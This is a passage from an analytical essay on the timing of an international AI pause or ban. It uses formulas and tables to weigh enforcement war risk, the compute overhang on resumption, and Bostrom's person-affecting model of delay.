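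The drafters chose a milder version, in which the chips keep running under supervision so that people can still use existing AI. This shortens the warning time, because a country that broke the agreement might be able to move quickly. The coalition must therefore stay ready to strike for as long as the ban lasts, which creates an annual enforcement hazard. Whether a modeller should use s or e depends partly on which version governments adopt.

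*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes an even purer case of a standing threat, a scenario with no agreement at all. Each country holds back its AI development because rivals threaten to sabotage it. The threats escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. Any new project could set off another confrontation, so there is no point at which the danger has passed.

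The historical precedents also look more like a series of crises than one early confrontation that settled the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as evidence that this kind of enforcement works. The MIRI drafters note that it followed several rounds of UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, which came to light in 2010, and the 2015 agreement. In Iraq, UN weapons inspections began after the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States and Britain bombed the country over non-compliance in 1998. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions.

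This affects how long a ban should last. Take a forecast that enforcing a thirty-year ban carries a 10% risk of catastrophic war. If the whole risk falls at the start, thirty years remains the best length and the chance of survival is 86.5%. If it is spread evenly, it amounts to 0.35% a year, and the planner does better to stop after about 15 years, which gives 89.3%. (If enforcement gets harder as the pause ages, as in Gan's model of a US–China agreement, even spreading is wrong too.)

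Some measures could make a standing threat less dangerous. The MIRI drafters suggest that American and Chinese officials could agree to install kill switches, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's chip clusters without firing a missile. Carlsmith mentions that countries might deliberately build data centres to be easy to attack if cooperation breaks down. Either measure would shorten a confrontation but would also give a hostile government a new way to start one.

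### Counting only the difference a ban makes

The value of s should include only the war risk that the ban adds. Let g be the chance of catastrophic war or sabotage with the ban, and w the chance without it. The net shock is

s = (g − w)/(1 − w)

If the ban carries a 10% risk and an unrestrained race carries 4%, the net shock is 6.3%. If the ban carries 4% and the race 10%, the net shock is −6.7%, so the ban improves the chance of survival even before any safety work. If the race carries a 5% risk of catastrophic war, the total risk a thirty-year ban can carry and still be worthwhile rises from 16.7% to 20.9%.

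There are good reasons to think w is above zero. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines the fear that the United States could use advanced AI to gain lasting military dominance and threaten other countries' survival. A rival that believed this might attack first and accept the risk of nuclear escalation as the lesser evil. The fear would be enough to cause a war even if such dominance were technically impossible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If they are right about how states would behave, governments will attack AI projects with or without a ban.

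Supporters of a ban can build a strong case on this. In a race, the projects that frighten other countries most are American and Chinese, so a preventive attack would hit a nuclear superpower. Under a ban that both superpowers lead, the likely targets are much weaker, and most have no nuclear weapons. The ban also removes the main reason for a preventive war, because nobody is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. It may also need less force than it appears to. Carlsmith points out that two countries which take the extinction risk seriously may each prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In his illustration, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if neither rushes. With those numbers, neither country would have an obvious motive to cheat, and cutting the risk from 50% to 10% would be worth a shock of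 up to 44%.

The opposing case starts with governments that don't share this fear. Carlsmith notes that a country which thinks the alignment risk isn't real may rush ahead whatever others do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death, though they think those odds are badly wrong. The ban creates a new reason for war with such a state. Other countries might resent a new data centre but would probably live with it if there were no ban. By joining the ban, they have declared the data centre a threat to their survival and given any member the right to bomb it, perhaps on mistaken intelligence.

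The same critics can argue that w is small. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that the military advantages of reaching AGI first are uncertain and easy to overstate, because armies adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would be unlikely to win a major war easily. Policymakers who accept this have less reason to race in secret. The United States could also reassure its rivals without giving up AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers public commitments, rules for how AI systems treat other countries' sovereignty, and other ways to make an attack on rivals costly or impossible. It concedes that these measures would probably not satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would be both dominant and hostile, but suggests they might satisfy one that was only worried. If the measures work, the ban should be compared with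 a race in which governments have already reduced the risk of war.

Both sides are tempted to assume that leaders believe one thing when estimating g and another when estimating w. If leaders think superintelligence will bring dominance, a race is dangerous, but a ban is also hard to enforce because cheating looks attractive. If they think it will kill everyone, they will mostly comply with a ban, but they might also slow down or accept intrusive safety rules without one. If they think it is another useful technology, a race is fairly peaceful, but few of them would sign a ban or go to war to uphold it. An estimate of s that takes g from one of these cases and w from another compares two policies that no single set of leaders would face.

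Sabotage in a race would also delay AI. If attacks by rivals postponed the launch by two years and safety research continued in the meantime, the chance of survival without a ban would be 83.5%, before accounting for the risk of war. A model that counts the violence of a race but not this delay would overstate the value of a ban.

### What evidence could size the shock

The published disagreement about war over AI is mostly about w. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end on the likelihood of preventive conflict and a group led by Burdette at the low end. Switching from one view to the other would change the net shock a great deal, and might change its sign, even if the estimate of the ban's own danger stayed the same.

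General forecasts of nuclear war cover risks from all causes. The LessWrong commenter, for example, put nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year, which comes to 26% over thirty years. Most of that risk would exist without a ban, so it belongs in b, and the 26% can't be compared directly with the break-even shock of 16.7%. To get s from such a forecast, an analyst would have to ask the same forecasters for the risk with and without a ban, then take the difference.

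The MIRI drafters' precedents for Protective Actions include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, Stuxnet, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the three set off a nuclear or great-power war. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if each attack had carried a 20% chance of starting such a war, all three would have avoided one about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). None of the targets had nuclear weapons, either, so these attacks provide almost no evidence about Yudkowsky's North Korean case.

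An analyst can at least estimate the shock as the product of three numbers that are easier to argue about: the chance that the coalition ends up attacking a country able to start a catastrophic war, the chance that the attack leads to one, and the share of the future's value that would be lost. If these are 20%, 10% and 50%, the shock is 1%, which is small enough for every ban in the table above to remain worthwhile. If they are 50%, 30% and 100%, it is 15%, and a ten-year ban is no longer worthwhile. Both sets of inputs are guesses, and neither seems absurd. The last number is partly a moral judgement, since a North Korean nuclear attack could kill millions of people without ending civilisation.

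The chance of defiance and the chance that defiance leads to war also interact. Yudkowsky wants the coalition to state its threat bluntly because leaders have started wars after misreading softer language, citing Hitler's reading of British warnings over Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A blunt threat should make defiance rarer, but it also makes it harder for the coalition to back down. Suppose a vague threat leaves a 30% chance of defiance and a 5% chance that defiance leads to catastrophic war, while a blunt threat changes those chances to 10% and 20%. The blunt threat then raises the overall risk of catastrophic war from 1.5% to 2%. It may still be the better policy, because after a vague threat the coalition would usually give way when a country defied it, and the ban would fail.

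If China refused, the coalition would lack one of its two leaders and the holdout would be a nuclear superpower. Lifland names the MIRI draft as one of two international deals worth seeking, but doesn't suggest imposing it on China by force. Lifland's fallback is to resume American development slowly while also trying to slow China down.

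## Computing power that builds up during a pause: higher AI risk on resumption

Most slowdowns eventually end, either on schedule or because the agreement collapses. Some critics of pausing worry mainly about the overhang, the backlog of unused chips and algorithms that could make AI advance much faster after the restart. The overhang is the main reason to include a resumption penalty in the formula.

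### How an overhang builds up

Developers make AI more capable by using more computing power and better algorithms. During a ban on training frontier models, computing power can still get cheaper and algorithms can still improve. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the same budget buys 16 times as much after a ten-year ban, and better algorithms multiply that gain. A developer that resumes training can then build a far more capable model without building the intermediate ones first.

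Computing power built up during a pause could let developers jump to much more capable models when work resumes, skipping weaker models that people would have learned from. Researchers discover how AI systems fail by building and using them, and a fault is easier to correct in a weak system than in a very capable one. Governments and the public would also have had little practice with weaker systems.

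The argument was already familiar in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a debate from that year among people who all thought AI was dangerous. It explains that a six-month pause might slightly slow progress in algorithms but not in chips, so it would replace gradual progress with one big jump. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected an overhang to cause a takeoff too fast for researchers to study, and also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. If both points are right, a pause raises k and lowers r. The second point is somewhat weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with much stronger models than a pause in 2023 would have. Partly for this reason, some participants in the debate favoured waiting to pause until just before AI became dangerous.

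Bostrom's list also includes the overhang, and the AI Futures Project's latest plan, *AI 2040*, has revived the argument. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would run 25 times faster if their deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

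The plan also lets companies research new algorithms as long as they publish them, while a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost at once. As chips accumulate during the 2030s, more companies and countries would have enough to start their own intelligence explosion.

### Whether development would catch up

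According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang makes progress faster only if governments lift the limits suddenly or developers evade them, and developers can then return quickly to where they would have been without the pause. If development resumes at its old rate, a two-year pause delays everything by two years and k is 1. If development catches up completely, two years of progress arrive almost at once.

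AI Impacts expects something in between and gives several reasons to doubt that developers would catch up fully. A huge training run goes better if the developer has recently completed one a tenth of the size. AI products also bring in revenue, attract staff and speed up research, which helps developers build the next generation, and a pause interrupts this process. Governments could also reduce the jump by raising the limit on training runs gradually.

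Another objection to pausing is that a leading company which stops on its own gives up its lead. This objection and the overhang objection can't both apply at full strength. A company that can catch up quickly after the pause keeps most of its lead but there is a large overhang, while one that can't catch up quickly loses its lead but there is little overhang.

*Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, a 2023 essay, argues that a pause would also shrink the overhang. With less demand from AI companies, investors would put less money into chips and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so extra spending after the pause couldn't make up all the lost time. The essay adds that if the last stage before superintelligence would take a couple of years even without an overhang, researchers would lose valuable time only if developers used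 up the overhang fast enough to shorten that stage to months.

A commenter replied that chipmakers also sell to gamers and to companies running existing models, so a pause on training wouldn't reduce demand by much. The commenter estimated that after three years the largest training run could be effectively about 32,000 times bigger, with a factor of 64 from chips, another 64 from algorithms and 8 from higher spending. The factor for chips assumes that they improve fourfold every year; if they doubled every two and a half years, it would be 2.3. Another commenter thought that a pause covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem, because all other research would continue. A stricter pause could therefore have a lower k, though it would be harder to enforce.

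AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents and found none. In its LessWrong discussion, one participant conceded that land speed records had shown a partial overhang that didn't last, and that the US Navy might have shown something similar between the world wars. But a useful precedent would be a technology that people held back while its main inputs kept improving, and *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a good one exists. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that a pause in AI wouldn't create an overhang.

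Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the idea that racing prevents an overhang. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website, they argue that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster systems run. Training can also require far more chips than running the finished model, so the end of a training run frees hardware for many copies. They note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the overhang in 2023 as a reason to move quickly, then began building far more computing hardware. Altman's conduct doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong, but their first point affects k, because if a sudden jump is likely even without a pause, k is closer to 1.

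### A fixed multiplier favours longer pauses

An analyst who is confident that there will be an overhang still has to decide how the danger depends on the length of the pause. The simplest assumption is that k is the same for any length. In the shared example (p0 = 20%, r = 0.1, b = 0.1% a year), a k of 1.5 lengthens the best pause from 30.1 years to 34.1. The best time to launch is still when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%, but the risk starts 50% higher, so safety work needs another four years to reach that level. The chance of survival falls only from 96.1% to 95.7%.

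Short pauses don't leave time for this. With k = 1.5, a pause must last 4.2 years to do better than launching at once. If governments can sustain a pause for only a year, it does worse than launching at once when k exceeds 1.10.

k should be an average over the ways a pause might end. If an uncontrolled restart would raise the risk by 50% and has a 20% chance of happening, while an orderly one would add nothing, k is 1.10. That is just enough to cancel the benefit of a one-year pause.

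Safety work may not be able to reduce all of the added danger. If a pause gives more countries the chips to launch superintelligence, for example, one of them might launch recklessly however good the available safety techniques are. A modeller can represent this as a constant amount, a, added to the transition risk:

V(t) = e^(−bt) · (1 − a − p0·e^(−rt))

Waiting longer doesn't reduce a, so a acts almost like a one-time shock. Adding 5 percentage points moves the best pause length only from 30.1 to 30.6 years and cuts the chance of survival to 91.2%. A one-time shock of 5% would leave the best length unchanged and give a 91.3% chance of survival. The table shows how large each kind of penalty can be before a pause of a given length becomes worse than launching at once.

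| Length of pause | Break-even multiplier (k) | Break-even constant addition (a) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.8 points |
| 2 years | 1.21 | 3.5 points |
| 10 years | 2.61 | 11.8 points |
| 30 years | 17.6 | 16.6 points |

A thirty-year pause can withstand a very large multiplier but not a large constant addition.

### A penalty that grows with the pause

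If unused chips and algorithms accumulate, k should rise with the length of the pause. Suppose it grows at a constant rate g, so that k = e^(gt). The transition risk after t years is then

p0 · e^(−(r − g)t)

The growing penalty therefore reduces the effective rate of safety progress from r to r − g. Safety research may be advancing as fast as before, but part of each year's progress only offsets that year's increase in the risk of resuming.

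| Growth of the penalty (g) | Effective safety progress (r − g) | Best length of pause | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 30.1 years | 96.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 46.4 years | 93.6% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 71.8 years | 88.6% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 78.8 years | 84.0% |
| 0.095 | 0.005 | 36.5 years | 80.3% |
| 0.096 or more | 0.004 or less | none | 80% |

At first, a growing penalty lengthens the best pause because the risk takes longer to fall to an acceptable level. But each year of waiting also reduces the risk by less, so the planner accepts a higher risk at launch. Halving the effective rate from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the acceptable risk only from 1% to 2%, so the slower progress has the larger effect and the best pause gets longer. At a rate of 0.005, the acceptable risk is 16.7%, close to the initial 20%, so a much shorter wait is enough. Once the rate drops to 0.004 (0.4%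 a year), safety progress no longer makes up for the background hazard even in the first year, and there is no reason to wait. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his model, where both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch.

The survival column matters more than the length of the pause. A planner with an effective rate of 0.01 would ideally wait 79 years, but this would raise the chance of survival by only four percentage points. If the pause were likely to end after ten years, or carried even a small annual enforcement hazard, most or all of that gain would disappear.

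Forethought's figures give some idea of how fast the penalty might grow. Going from 25 times faster in 2033 to 600 times faster in 2040 means that the potential speed of an intelligence explosion rises by 57% a year. At that pace, g reaches 0.096 if each doubling of speed raises the transition risk by 16%. Nobody has measured how risk depends on speed, but 16% is not an extreme assumption. (The calculation treats an uncontrolled restart as certain. If it is only a possibility, speed has to matter more before the case for waiting disappears.)

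### The same computing power as a resource

More computing power can also make the restart safer. Gan shows how in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model of the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, a company in this model uses half of its computing power for capability research, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

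Suppose the company starts a year late. It now has four times as much computing power, so an eighth of the total provides as much capability research as half did before. Gan calls this the replay identity:

x0·e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x0 · K(u)

Here x0 is the usual share for capability research, τ is the delay, G is the growth rate of computing power, and K(u) is the amount the company has after u months. Computing power grows by a factor of e^(Gτ) during the delay, so dividing the share by the same factor keeps the research budget on its original path, and every milestone arrives exactly a year late. The company can use the remaining seven-eighths for safety research or for customers.

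A company in a race would have little reason to limit research to an eighth of its computing power. If it went back to using half, it would have four times as much computing power for research as it had originally, which in Gan's model doubles the speed of research. After a one-year pause at the start, it would reach the final milestone only 5.2 months late. The replay therefore requires a regulator that can limit capability research after the pause as well as during it. With a one-year pause and an 18-month replay, any annual hazard from enforcement applies for 30 months. At 0.5% a year, the total enforcement risk rises from 0.5% to 1.2%.

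Forethought and Gan describe much the same stock of chips under different conditions. Companies can put the extra computing power into safety if regulation survives the end of the pause, or use it to race if the agreement collapses. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* suggests that countries could also use the chips while an agreement holds, by banning methods that are efficient but hard to monitor, such as AI reasoning that people can't read, and making up the lost performance with more computing power.

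### Letting computing power grow or stopping it

Governments could avoid much of the build-up by halting chip production during the pause. Based on Gan's figures, this probably wouldn't reduce safety research much. The table assumes that the company waits one year, then puts everything it doesn't need for the replay into safety research and serves no customers.

| Computing power doubles every | Share needed for the replay | Speed of safety research, compared with usual |
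| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 2.59 times |
| 12 months | 25% | 2.44 times |
| 24 months | 35.4% | 2.30 times |
| No growth | 50% | 2.08 times |

Gan assumes that each additional chip helps safety research less than the one before, so stopping growth altogether slows that research by only a fifth. Stopping growth also leaves far less unused computing power to be released if the pause collapses. If safety research depends more on computing power than Gan assumes, stopping growth is less attractive.

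Continued growth in computing power also makes an agreement easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a US–China agreement in which the time a trailing country would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years of compliance.

Limiting computing power might slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A freeze would then limit both parts of the overhang. But the paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which Forethought fears and which a freeze on chips would do less to prevent.

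### Whether speed itself is dangerous

Gan also finds that a pause can reduce risk even with no safety progress and no regulation after the restart, which is nearly the opposite of the overhang argument. In his example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed. If the company pauses for a year at the start while computing power stands still, the pause only adds exposure to existing AI, and the chance rises to 75.7%. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the company moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster, and the chance falls to 70.3%.

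Waiting adds 0.028 to total hazard, but the faster catch-up subtracts 0.201 because it shortens the time spent with each dangerous model. Gan assumes that the other source of danger, the "step hazard" of training a more capable model, depends only on how far capability advances, not on how fast. This assumption leaves much of the overhang worry out of the calculation, because it implies that researchers with half as long to test each new model would miss no more faults.

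Gan's assumption is the neutral case, ζ = 1, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for how hazard depends on speed. He acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if ζ is higher. With the rest of his example unchanged, the one-year pause stops being beneficial at a ζ of about 1.6. At ζ = 2, where doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, the pause raises the chance of losing control from 75% to 77.7%.

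Applying the same proportional change in hazard to an initial risk of 20% gives a k of roughly 1.07 at ζ = 2 and 1.3 at ζ = 3. A one-year pause in the shared example breaks even at k = 1.10, so it would be worthwhile at ζ = 2 but not at ζ = 3.

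## Bostrom's model for people now alive: how the moral standard changes the weight of enforcement risk

The calculations so far treat a launch in thirty years as just as good as a launch today, if humanity survives until then. This impersonal standard counts the interests of everyone who may ever live. Bostrom's February 2026 timing model uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and those who die during a slowdown gain nothing from the safer AI at the end of it. Waiting therefore does a lot of harm on this standard, even without counting the risks of enforcement.

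### Forty years of life against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and people live another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once then gives people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

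For a planner who can choose the date, let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1400). The expected remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

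Suppose that the transition risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting brings a year of ordinary life, which is worth m1 as a share of the 1,400-year prize, and a gain in safety of about r·p. It costs m0·(1 − p), the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The gains and the cost are equal when p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and the best launch date is

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

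or zero if the result is negative. At r = 0.1 the planner should launch once the transition risk is down to 19.4%, compared with 1% under Binder's rule, which ignores ordinary deaths.

Bostrom tabulates the best delay for a wide range of inputs. Most are under ten years, and many are zero. The entry for an initial risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year is wrong. It is listed as 14.3 years, but a LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model got about 31.4, and the formula confirms that figure. The neighbouring entry, for an initial risk of 80%, is correctly listed as 14.3 years, so this was probably a copying error. The error doesn't affect the paper's other results.

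The paper then adds refinements, some of which lengthen the best delay and some of which shorten it. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the basic model gives a best delay of 9.4 years. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before raises it to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life then count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if the model also accounts for most people's unwillingness to risk losing a normal lifespan for an even chance of doubling it.

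### Adding an enforcement hazard

Bostrom's model has no separate term for enforcement. If enforcement adds a yearly chance e of a catastrophe that kills everyone, that chance simply adds to each person's death rate until the launch, and the best delay becomes

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0·(m0 + e + r)/(m0 + e − m1))

The table compares this with Binder's formula, using illustrative inputs of p0 = 50% and r = 0.1. The initial risk is higher than the 20% in the shared example. Launching at once would give 700 expected years of life and a 50% chance that humanity survives.

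| Annual enforcement hazard | Best delay for people now alive | Their expected years of life | Best delay for humanity's survival | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5 years | 899 | 39.2 years | 95.2% |
| 0.5% | 8.0 years | 861 | 21.8 years | 82.8% |
| 1% | 6.8 years | 830 | 16.2 years | 75.4% |
| 2% | 4.9 years | 783 | 10.6 years | 66.2% |

An enforcement hazard of 1% a year shortens the best delay by a little over a quarter on the person-affecting standard and by well over half on the impersonal one. People already face a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so the extra 1% multiplies their yearly risk by 1.4. It multiplies the yearly risk to humanity as a whole by eleven.

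Overlooking the hazard is therefore a smaller mistake on the person-affecting standard. A planner who overlooked the 1% hazard and waited 9.5 years would leave people with 818 expected years instead of 830. On the impersonal standard, a planner who also overlooked it and waited 39 years would cut the chance of survival from 75.4% to 64.3%.

It would be easy to conclude that someone who cares only about people now alive can be relaxed about enforcement. But ordinary deaths have already used up part of the benefit of waiting, and what remains may be very small. The break-even value on this standard is

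e = (p0·r + m1)/(1 − p0) − m0

At p0 = 50% it is 7.6% a year, compared with 9.9% in Binder's model. At the shared example's p0 of 20%, it is only 0.09% a year, compared with 2.4%, because ordinary mortality cancels nearly all of the 2.5% gain from the first year of safety work. The best delay is then three and a half months, and almost any enforcement hazard removes the case for delay.

For long slowdowns at this level of AI risk, the choice of moral standard matters more than any plausible estimate of e. The 30-year wait that Binder's model favours in the shared example would reduce the expected remaining life of people now alive from 1,120 years to 676, even if enforcement carried no risk.

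### A short pause once AGI exists

Assuming a constant rate of safety progress may understate what a well-timed pause can do. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after the first AGI-capable system exists, when they can study it and use it to help with safety work. In his multiphase model, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would fall to 35% in less than four months and to 26% after 1.3 years. These rates are assumptions, and the model's results would be quite different if early progress were slow.

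If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years across the eight scenarios in Bostrom's paper. It is exactly 1.3 years in four of them, because progress slows sharply at that point and further waiting achieves much less.

Bostrom also considers a version in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, and the death rate during the pause doubles from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20. He attributes the increase to near-AGI systems rather than to enforcement of the pause. Such systems might spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics and public knowledge, or raise the stakes between countries until a major war breaks out.

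The arithmetic would be the same if the extra deaths came from enforcement, so these results also apply when e is 2.5% a year. The table is for a scenario where AGI is available immediately and progress in the third stage is 5% a year.

| Initial AI risk | Best pause, normal mortality | Best pause, doubled mortality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
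| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

Bostrom describes the overall effect as "fairly modest". At an initial risk of 50% there is no effect, because safety progress is fast enough before the 1.3-year mark to outweigh even the higher death rate, and too slow afterwards to justify waiting at either rate. When the basic formula includes these stages but not the refinements, the 1.3-year pause stays optimal until e reaches 7.8% a year, a total enforcement risk of nearly 10% over the pause.

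A pause at this stage might well be unusually hard to enforce, though. Governments would have to stop people from using existing systems when those systems were most valuable. A yearly hazard estimated for an earlier ban on training runs could be much too low for this pause.

The multiphase model is also much less favourable to slowing down before AGI exists. Bostrom lets the planner shorten the time until AGI as well as choose a pause afterwards. If AGI would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years before it would normally have arrived. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, a government-enforced slowdown during those five years would do harm even if it carried no risk of war.

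In another version, the planner can test the system during the pause and launch when the results look good enough. When AGI is available at once and third-stage progress is 5% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch by 2.2 percentage points. Over the additional time, an enforcement hazard of 0.5% a year would offset about a quarter of that reduction. But testing ends some pauses early. If third-stage progress is 10% a year, it shortens the average pause by two years, and a modeller should then count the lower exposure to enforcement risk as a benefit of testing.

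### The same war on two standards

So far, e has been a chance that everyone dies. To include a war that most people survive, a modeller has to convert it into an equivalent yearly hazard, and the conversion depends on the moral standard.

Bostrom notes that the transition risk of the AI launch can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On the person-affecting standard, a war's hazard can likewise be calculated as its yearly probability multiplied by the fraction of people it would kill. On the impersonal standard, the multiplier is instead the share of humanity's long-term future that would be lost.

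Suppose a war has a 1% chance of happening each year. If it happened, it would kill a tenth of humanity, and there would be a 1% chance that civilisation would never recover. The war's risk is 1% × 10%, or 0.1% a year, in the person-affecting model and 1% × 1%, or 0.01% a year, in the impersonal model.

The enforcement risk is ten times as large for people now alive (the person-affecting standard) as for humanity's survival, but it changes the best delay less. At p0 = 50% and r = 0.1, it shortens the delay by about four months for people now alive and by about eleven months for humanity's survival. The effect is smaller for people now alive because enforcement adds 0.1% to a death rate of 2.5%, which raises the risk of waiting by 4%. For humanity's survival, it adds 0.01% to a background hazard of 0.1%, which raises the risk by 10%.

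This conversion assumes that the survivors' prospects stay the same. Suppose instead that the war also delays superintelligence by 50 years and that safety research makes no progress during that time. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, only 29% of the survivors would live to see the launch. Counting those who die in the war, about 74% of the population would die before the launch, so the hazard on the person-affecting standard is closer to 0.74% a year than 0.1%. The hazard on the impersonal standard is still 0.01% a year if the delay does no permanent damage.

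Other enforcement harms are larger on the impersonal standard. If a surveillance regime became a permanent dictatorship but killed nobody and still launched superintelligence safely, people now alive would lose no years of life. Their lives might be much worse, and a modeller could include this by lowering the value of each year after the launch. The same regime could deprive future generations of most of what made the future worth having. People who think war is the main danger of enforcement may therefore disagree about e with people who worry more about permanent control, partly because they are using different standards.

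Counting deaths as a fraction also makes very different events look equal. A war that was certain to kill a tenth of humanity would cause the same immediate loss of expected years of life as a 10% chance of extinction. One LessWrong commenter used this point to object to Bostrom's 97% limit, arguing that by the same arithmetic it would be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives, which almost everyone would find horrifying. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97% of people, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

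Bostrom replied that the 97% figure only marks where life expectancy stops rising and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed, and there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop. Those are good reasons not to treat the two cases as morally equivalent, and they also apply to enforcement. A government that starts a war kills people directly, while one that allows a launch exposes them to a risk. An expected-value model that counts only years of life doesn't account for this difference.

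### Objections to charging ordinary deaths to a slowdown

Deaths from ordinary causes make up most of the harm from delay in Bostrom's model, and many critics dispute whether they should count for so much. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work did much to get people to care about. He also argues that the model counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that a decision this large should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

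Häggström thinks the paper's stated limits give Bostrom an excuse for its reckless conclusions, because he can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom gave other critics much the same answer on LessWrong. He doesn't regard the person-affecting view as correct on its own, but thinks it may deserve some weight in a more complete view. He said people want their children and grandchildren to have long lives, which favours waiting, but also want their parents and grandparents to live longer, which favours haste. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

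Another participant accepted that governments don't weigh future people equally, but thought this very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and it suggests trying a standard in between. The commenter who found the table error did so by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay for people now alive is eight months. Giving up 10% would leave them with 1,008 expected years instead of 1,120 and allow a delay of 11 years. By then the transition risk would be about 6%, compared with nearly 19% after eight months.

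Enforcement risk matters a good deal on this mixed standard. If it adds 0.5% a year, the same sacrifice allows a delay of only 8.3 years, and if it adds 1% a year, the delay falls to 6.5 years. The delay is shorter because part of the fixed sacrifice people are willing to make for the future would go toward accepting the dangers of policing the slowdown.

Critics also questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to avoid ordinary deaths. One argued that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, though he admits one could push the best launch date back considerably. Others suggested cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. But he expected cryonics to remain unpopular and noted that progress against ageing had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence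 might speed it up.

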